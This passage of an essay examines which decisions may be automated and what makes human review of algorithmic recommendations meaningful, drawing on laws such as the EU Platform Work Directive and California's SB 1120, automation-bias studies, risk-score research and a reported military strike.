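A camera and a clock can issue a parking fine. The rule is short and the driver can check the times, so the argument from opacity gives no reason to exclude automation here. Huq adds that a human reviewer has little to contribute when the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a time limit does. This is true of most fines, but a driver who overstayed to give first aid to a cyclist is relying on a fact that the rule left out, and Noto La Diega warns that nobody can identify such cases beforehand. A right to contest the fine before a human reviewer is a simple remedy that doesn't require excluding the camera.

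The aim of the tumour scan is uncontroversial, and later tests can usually show whether a reading was right. If an opaque network finds cancers that the best interpretable model misses, following the Lords committee's advice to wait for an explanation would delay some patients' diagnoses. Role-reversibility is irrelevant here because nobody is accusing the patient of anything. It would be reasonable to let the network read the scan if it has done well in trials under ordinary hospital conditions. The patient should still decide, with a doctor's help, whether to have surgery, because that decision depends on how they weigh a longer life against the risks of the operation.

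In a custody case, a court has to decide what is best for a child, and people disagree about how much stability, discipline, religion or contact with grandparents should count. Nobody can observe how the child would have fared with the other parent, so developers have no reliable outcome for training or testing a program. Huq's own limits rule out using a machine for this decision, as do Solove and Matsumi's arguments. Even a perfect explanation from the program would only show that its designers had chosen one view of a good childhood. Parents who fear a prejudiced judge might still prefer the program, which is a reason to have better judges and real appeals. A machine can reasonably do the parts that a public rule settles, such as calculating child support from both parents' incomes.

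A prison sentence mixes these elements. Part of it may be a prediction, and programs can be good at predictions. Chesterman records two objections to using them in sentencing: the state should generally punish people for crimes they have committed, not for those they might commit, and applying group statistics to an individual is stereotyping. Huq replies to the second objection that a judge who thinks young men with early arrests are dangerous is also generalising, with worse data. The first objection still stands, because a prediction does not determine how much punishment Loomis deserved.

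A legislature could set sentences by statute, using a published formula that converts the offence and the defendant's record into a number of years. The arguments from opacity and delegation would not rule out such a formula. Mandatory minimum sentences already work somewhat like this. Like a sentencing machine, they prevent the judge from showing mercy, so it is hard to justify allowing them but not the machine. Someone who accepts role-reversibility should probably object to both.

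The case for a human decision is stronger for a criminal sentence than for the estimates a judge consults in setting it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Loomis*, which allowed judges to consider risk scores but not to use them to determine whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be.

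## Human-only rules and what human decision-makers do in practice

Several laws and policies already allow only humans to make certain decisions about couriers' accounts, medical care, court judgments and nuclear weapons. These rules differ a good deal in what the human has to do.

### Rules that require a person to decide

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. It requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful. If software took or supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that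 job.

A directive obliges governments to pass laws, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their government has done so. The deadline for passing those laws was 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, and that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments intend to weaken existing labour law. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a figure of about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Most of them will have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for now.

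Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. The law binds health insurers and their contractors, and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is unnecessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A refusal must come with clear reasons, and the letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law requires a human only for decisions that go against the patient, so software may still approve a request by itself.

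France has restricted its courts' use of automated processing since 1978. Under *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which a committee of the National Assembly adopted, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. Article 47 of the French data protection act now has the same rule. For other important decisions, the amendment forbids only those based *solely* on such processing. The rule for courts omits "solely", which suggests that a French judge may not rest a sentence even partly on a personality score. A French court therefore probably could not consider COMPAS as one factor among several, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to do.

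China's rule is a judicial policy, not a statute, and the University of Oxford's survey of AI in criminal justice lists no dedicated Chinese legislation on the subject. The Supreme People's Court's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* took effect nationwide on 8 December 2022 and remains valid. Its English version states that "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. Judges may use the software's results only for reference, may refuse its help, and remain responsible for the judgment. The policy also promotes software that helps draft judgments and warns of rulings that deviate from the norm. A judge who receives such a warning may feel less free to disagree with it than the policy suggests.

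On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement that provides for no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to fire and does not mention warning systems, although a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles depends heavily on the system that produced it.

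No treaty in force reserves the decision to fire other weapons for a human. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so one military power can block a ban. Even if states decided to start negotiating, they would not be bound until they had agreed on a text and ratified it.

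### Deciding, following and signing

Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends suspending a courier for fraud. One manager investigates the complaint and decides without seeing the recommendation. Another sees a fraud score of 92 out of 100 before opening the file. A third clicks "approve" on every recommendation in a queue. At least on a literal reading of the directive, a human being took the decision in all three cases.

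The explanation the courier can expect differs in each case. The manager who investigated can say which deliveries looked suspicious and why. The one who clicked can say only that the software recommended it, so the decision is as opaque to the courier as the software is. The case of the manager who read the score and then the file is harder, because some of the reasons may be the manager's own and some may come from the score.

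ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the report, a computer had flagged the claims because the diagnosis did not match the list of approved tests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. California's law now seems to rule out the practice ProPublica described, because it requires the professional to review the individual case, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

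*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by software, so an organisation could avoid the restriction by having a person sign off on each decision. Fourteen stressed that a person must have discretion. Only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of them defined the word precisely. They did suggest that the person must be able to overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

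Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks that real review defeats the purpose of automation. If an organisation employed enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, it could have had them make the decisions in the first place. This is true when people must review every decision, but California's law allows an alternative. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 requests a week and its software approves 8,500 of them. At 15 minutes per request, doctors need 375 hours to review the remaining 1,500, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. The insurer saves 85% of the work, and a doctor still examines every request that might be refused.

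### Automation bias

People tend to defer to a computer's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias. They miss problems the computer did not flag and follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. Green cites research in which training reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect on radiologists in a study published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice cases, each radiologist read 40 mammograms, and for 12 of these the researchers had made the suggestion wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

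| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, so its figure is rough. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the network's mistakes should therefore expect them to miss many, particularly at night, when junior staff may be on duty.

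Language models give advice in persuasive prose, which might make the problem worse. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in the use of AI six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case. The researchers planted errors in the other half's advice on three of the six cases. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, yet those who received the flawed advice scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but its participants were better prepared than most people who will use such tools at work.

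An obvious remedy is to show the person how the system works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose models with practically the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

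Participants who saw the clear model with two inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were less able to notice and correct the mistake than people who could not. The researchers think the extra information may have overloaded them. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite the result as evidence that designs that seem easy to interpret may not measurably benefit their users.

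This result weakens the argument that interpretable models let an official catch errors, but not the argument that they help the person affected. The participants were online workers pricing strangers' apartments, whereas a refused applicant with a scorecard knows their own file and has a strong reason to look for errors in it.

### What judges do with risk scores

Judges often ignore risk scores. Since 2011, Kentucky has required its judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants they released, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same rating.

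A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided stronger evidence about cause and effect because it randomly assigned whether the judge received a score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. They also found that automatically following the recommendations of either the score or a large language model would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. An organisation therefore cannot assume that software makes better decisions than the person using it.

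Green concludes from studies like these that people usually override algorithms in detrimental ways. That is well supported where everyone agrees what a mistake is, but less clear for sentencing, as Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of Virginia shows. Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of certain felonies. Judges imposed longer sentences on those with high scores and shorter ones on those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges kept showing leniency to young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. This was poor prediction, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less to blame. The judges may have been deciding what defendants deserved, rather than how likely they were to reoffend.

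The best case for human oversight in Green's review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

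### Reasons that were not the cause

Someone who relies on an opaque recommendation can still write a good explanation. For example, a loan officer who would have approved the applicant with two missed payments might refuse the loan after seeing the network's estimate of 14%. The letter to the applicant would then read, "We refused your application because of two missed payments in the past year."

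The officer may sincerely believe this. The missed payments are real, lawful to consider and relevant to the decision. But they were not enough for a refusal, since this officer would have approved the same file without the score. The network's estimate changed the decision, and nobody knows what produced it. It may have depended mostly on the applicant's address. The letter hides this opacity, which an honest answer ("the computer rated you as a risk and I went along with it") would have revealed.

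When a machine decides with no human involved, the applicant at least knows that an explanation is missing. Here the applicant has an explanation from a named person, and will probably spend the next year avoiding missed payments. An appeal would not expose the problem either, because the file does show two missed payments.

People may be unaware that a score has influenced them, much as the shoppers in the stockings experiment were unaware of the effect of position. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. In one, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave 340 judges a hypothetical case. The same information about risk raised the share who would imprison a poor defendant from 46% to 61% and lowered the share who would imprison a better-off one from 60% to 44%. Hardly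 any judge would write "the defendant is poor" as a reason for prison, and most could probably find another reason in the file.

A lender cannot tell from a single letter whether this has happened, but it can measure how often it does by hiding the risk estimate from its officers in a random share of cases and comparing the results. Suppose officers refuse 20 in 100 files with two missed payments and a high risk estimate when they cannot see the estimate, and 70 in 100 when they can. Then the estimate made the difference in at least 50 of the 70 refusals (71%), even if every letter mentions only the missed payments.

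Like a judge's written reasons, the officer's reason could still justify the refusal if the lender applied it consistently. A regulator could easily check the lender's records to see whether officers also refuse most applicants who have two missed payments but a low estimated risk.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In war, too, it can be unclear what a human decision involved, and the consequences are far worse. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

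Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

All the explanations in the press are compatible with a human having made the final decision. Outdated intelligence could have misled an officer who never used a computer. If somebody ignored a warning, the right information existed but either did not reach or did not persuade the person who could have stopped the strike. If officers relied too heavily on Maven, their mistake would resemble that of the radiologists who accepted a wrong grade. These faults need different remedies, and outsiders cannot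 tell which occurred until the findings are published.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace raises doubt about whether officers really decided on each strike, but it doesn't settle the question, because many officers can work at once and they may have examined some of the targets weeks earlier. To judge whether anyone really decided to hit the building in Minab, an investigator would need to know how long the responsible officer spent on it, how old the newest image was, what the officer saw apart from Maven's output, and how many proposed targets officers had rejected that day.

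Having a human sign off on a decision also affects who takes the blame. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work sloppy. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some criticism, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

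### When a human decision is more than formal

The experiments and cases suggest five conditions under which a human decision-maker adds something that the software lacks.

The reviewer needs enough time to form their own view, and an organisation can estimate that time before it installs the system. If a platform's software flags 600 couriers a day and a fair look at each case takes 20 minutes, the platform needs 25 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A platform that employs only three is choosing in advance to have them approve most of the software's decisions without a fair look. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* treats judgment as a finite resource. A reviewer who has already examined 90 cases that day is likely to exercise less judgment on the next one.

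The person also needs information that did not come from the system. In an example from the same work, software flags someone as an armed threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that the person is carrying no weapon. The guard can catch this error without understanding the software. A loan officer who sees only the network's estimate and the 50 inputs will not discover that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, though a telephone call to the applicant might be enough to reveal it.

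The outcome of a well-known Cold War case depended on this kind of information. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Human control would have been worth much less if Petrov had seen only the system's output.

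The timing of the recommendation also matters. Ujué Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments, published in 2024, in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. Green likewise reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve the results. A lender could have its officers enter a provisional answer before they see the estimate, which would also create a record of every case in which the estimate changed an officer's mind.

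Reviewers must be able to depart from the score in practice as well as on paper. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, but nothing for agreement. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the software take half an hour when agreeing takes one click. Asking for the same written reasons either way would be fairer. The Platform Work Directive helps by protecting reviewers from dismissal, though a platform could still set targets that only a fast reviewer can meet.

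Finally, somebody outside the team has to check how often people depart from the recommendation, and whether they are right to. A reviewer who never disagrees in thousands of cases is probably signing. Regulators in Europe have warned that they may treat such decisions as fully automated. But a healthy-looking rate of disagreement proves little by itself. Suppose software recommends 1,000 suspensions, of which 50 are mistakes, and compare two reviewers who each overturn 49:

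| | Mistakes corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer who overturns at random | about 2 | about 47 | about 95 |

Both reviewers override 4.9% of recommendations, but the second leaves many more wrong outcomes than the 50 the software would have left alone. To tell the reviewers apart, an auditor must reinvestigate a sample of cases. Another method comes from airports, which insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine to see whether they notice. A platform could similarly add invented cases containing known errors to the queue, so that no real courier suffers if the reviewer misses one.

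Green would require agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions, and to win public approval, before they adopt a system. The requirement seems reasonable for courts and welfare agencies, which can run a trial like the one in Dane County. The Platform Work Directive instead requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. It does not specifically require them to report how often their human reviewers disagree with the software, but national laws could add that requirement, and 23 governments had yet to finish writing theirs.
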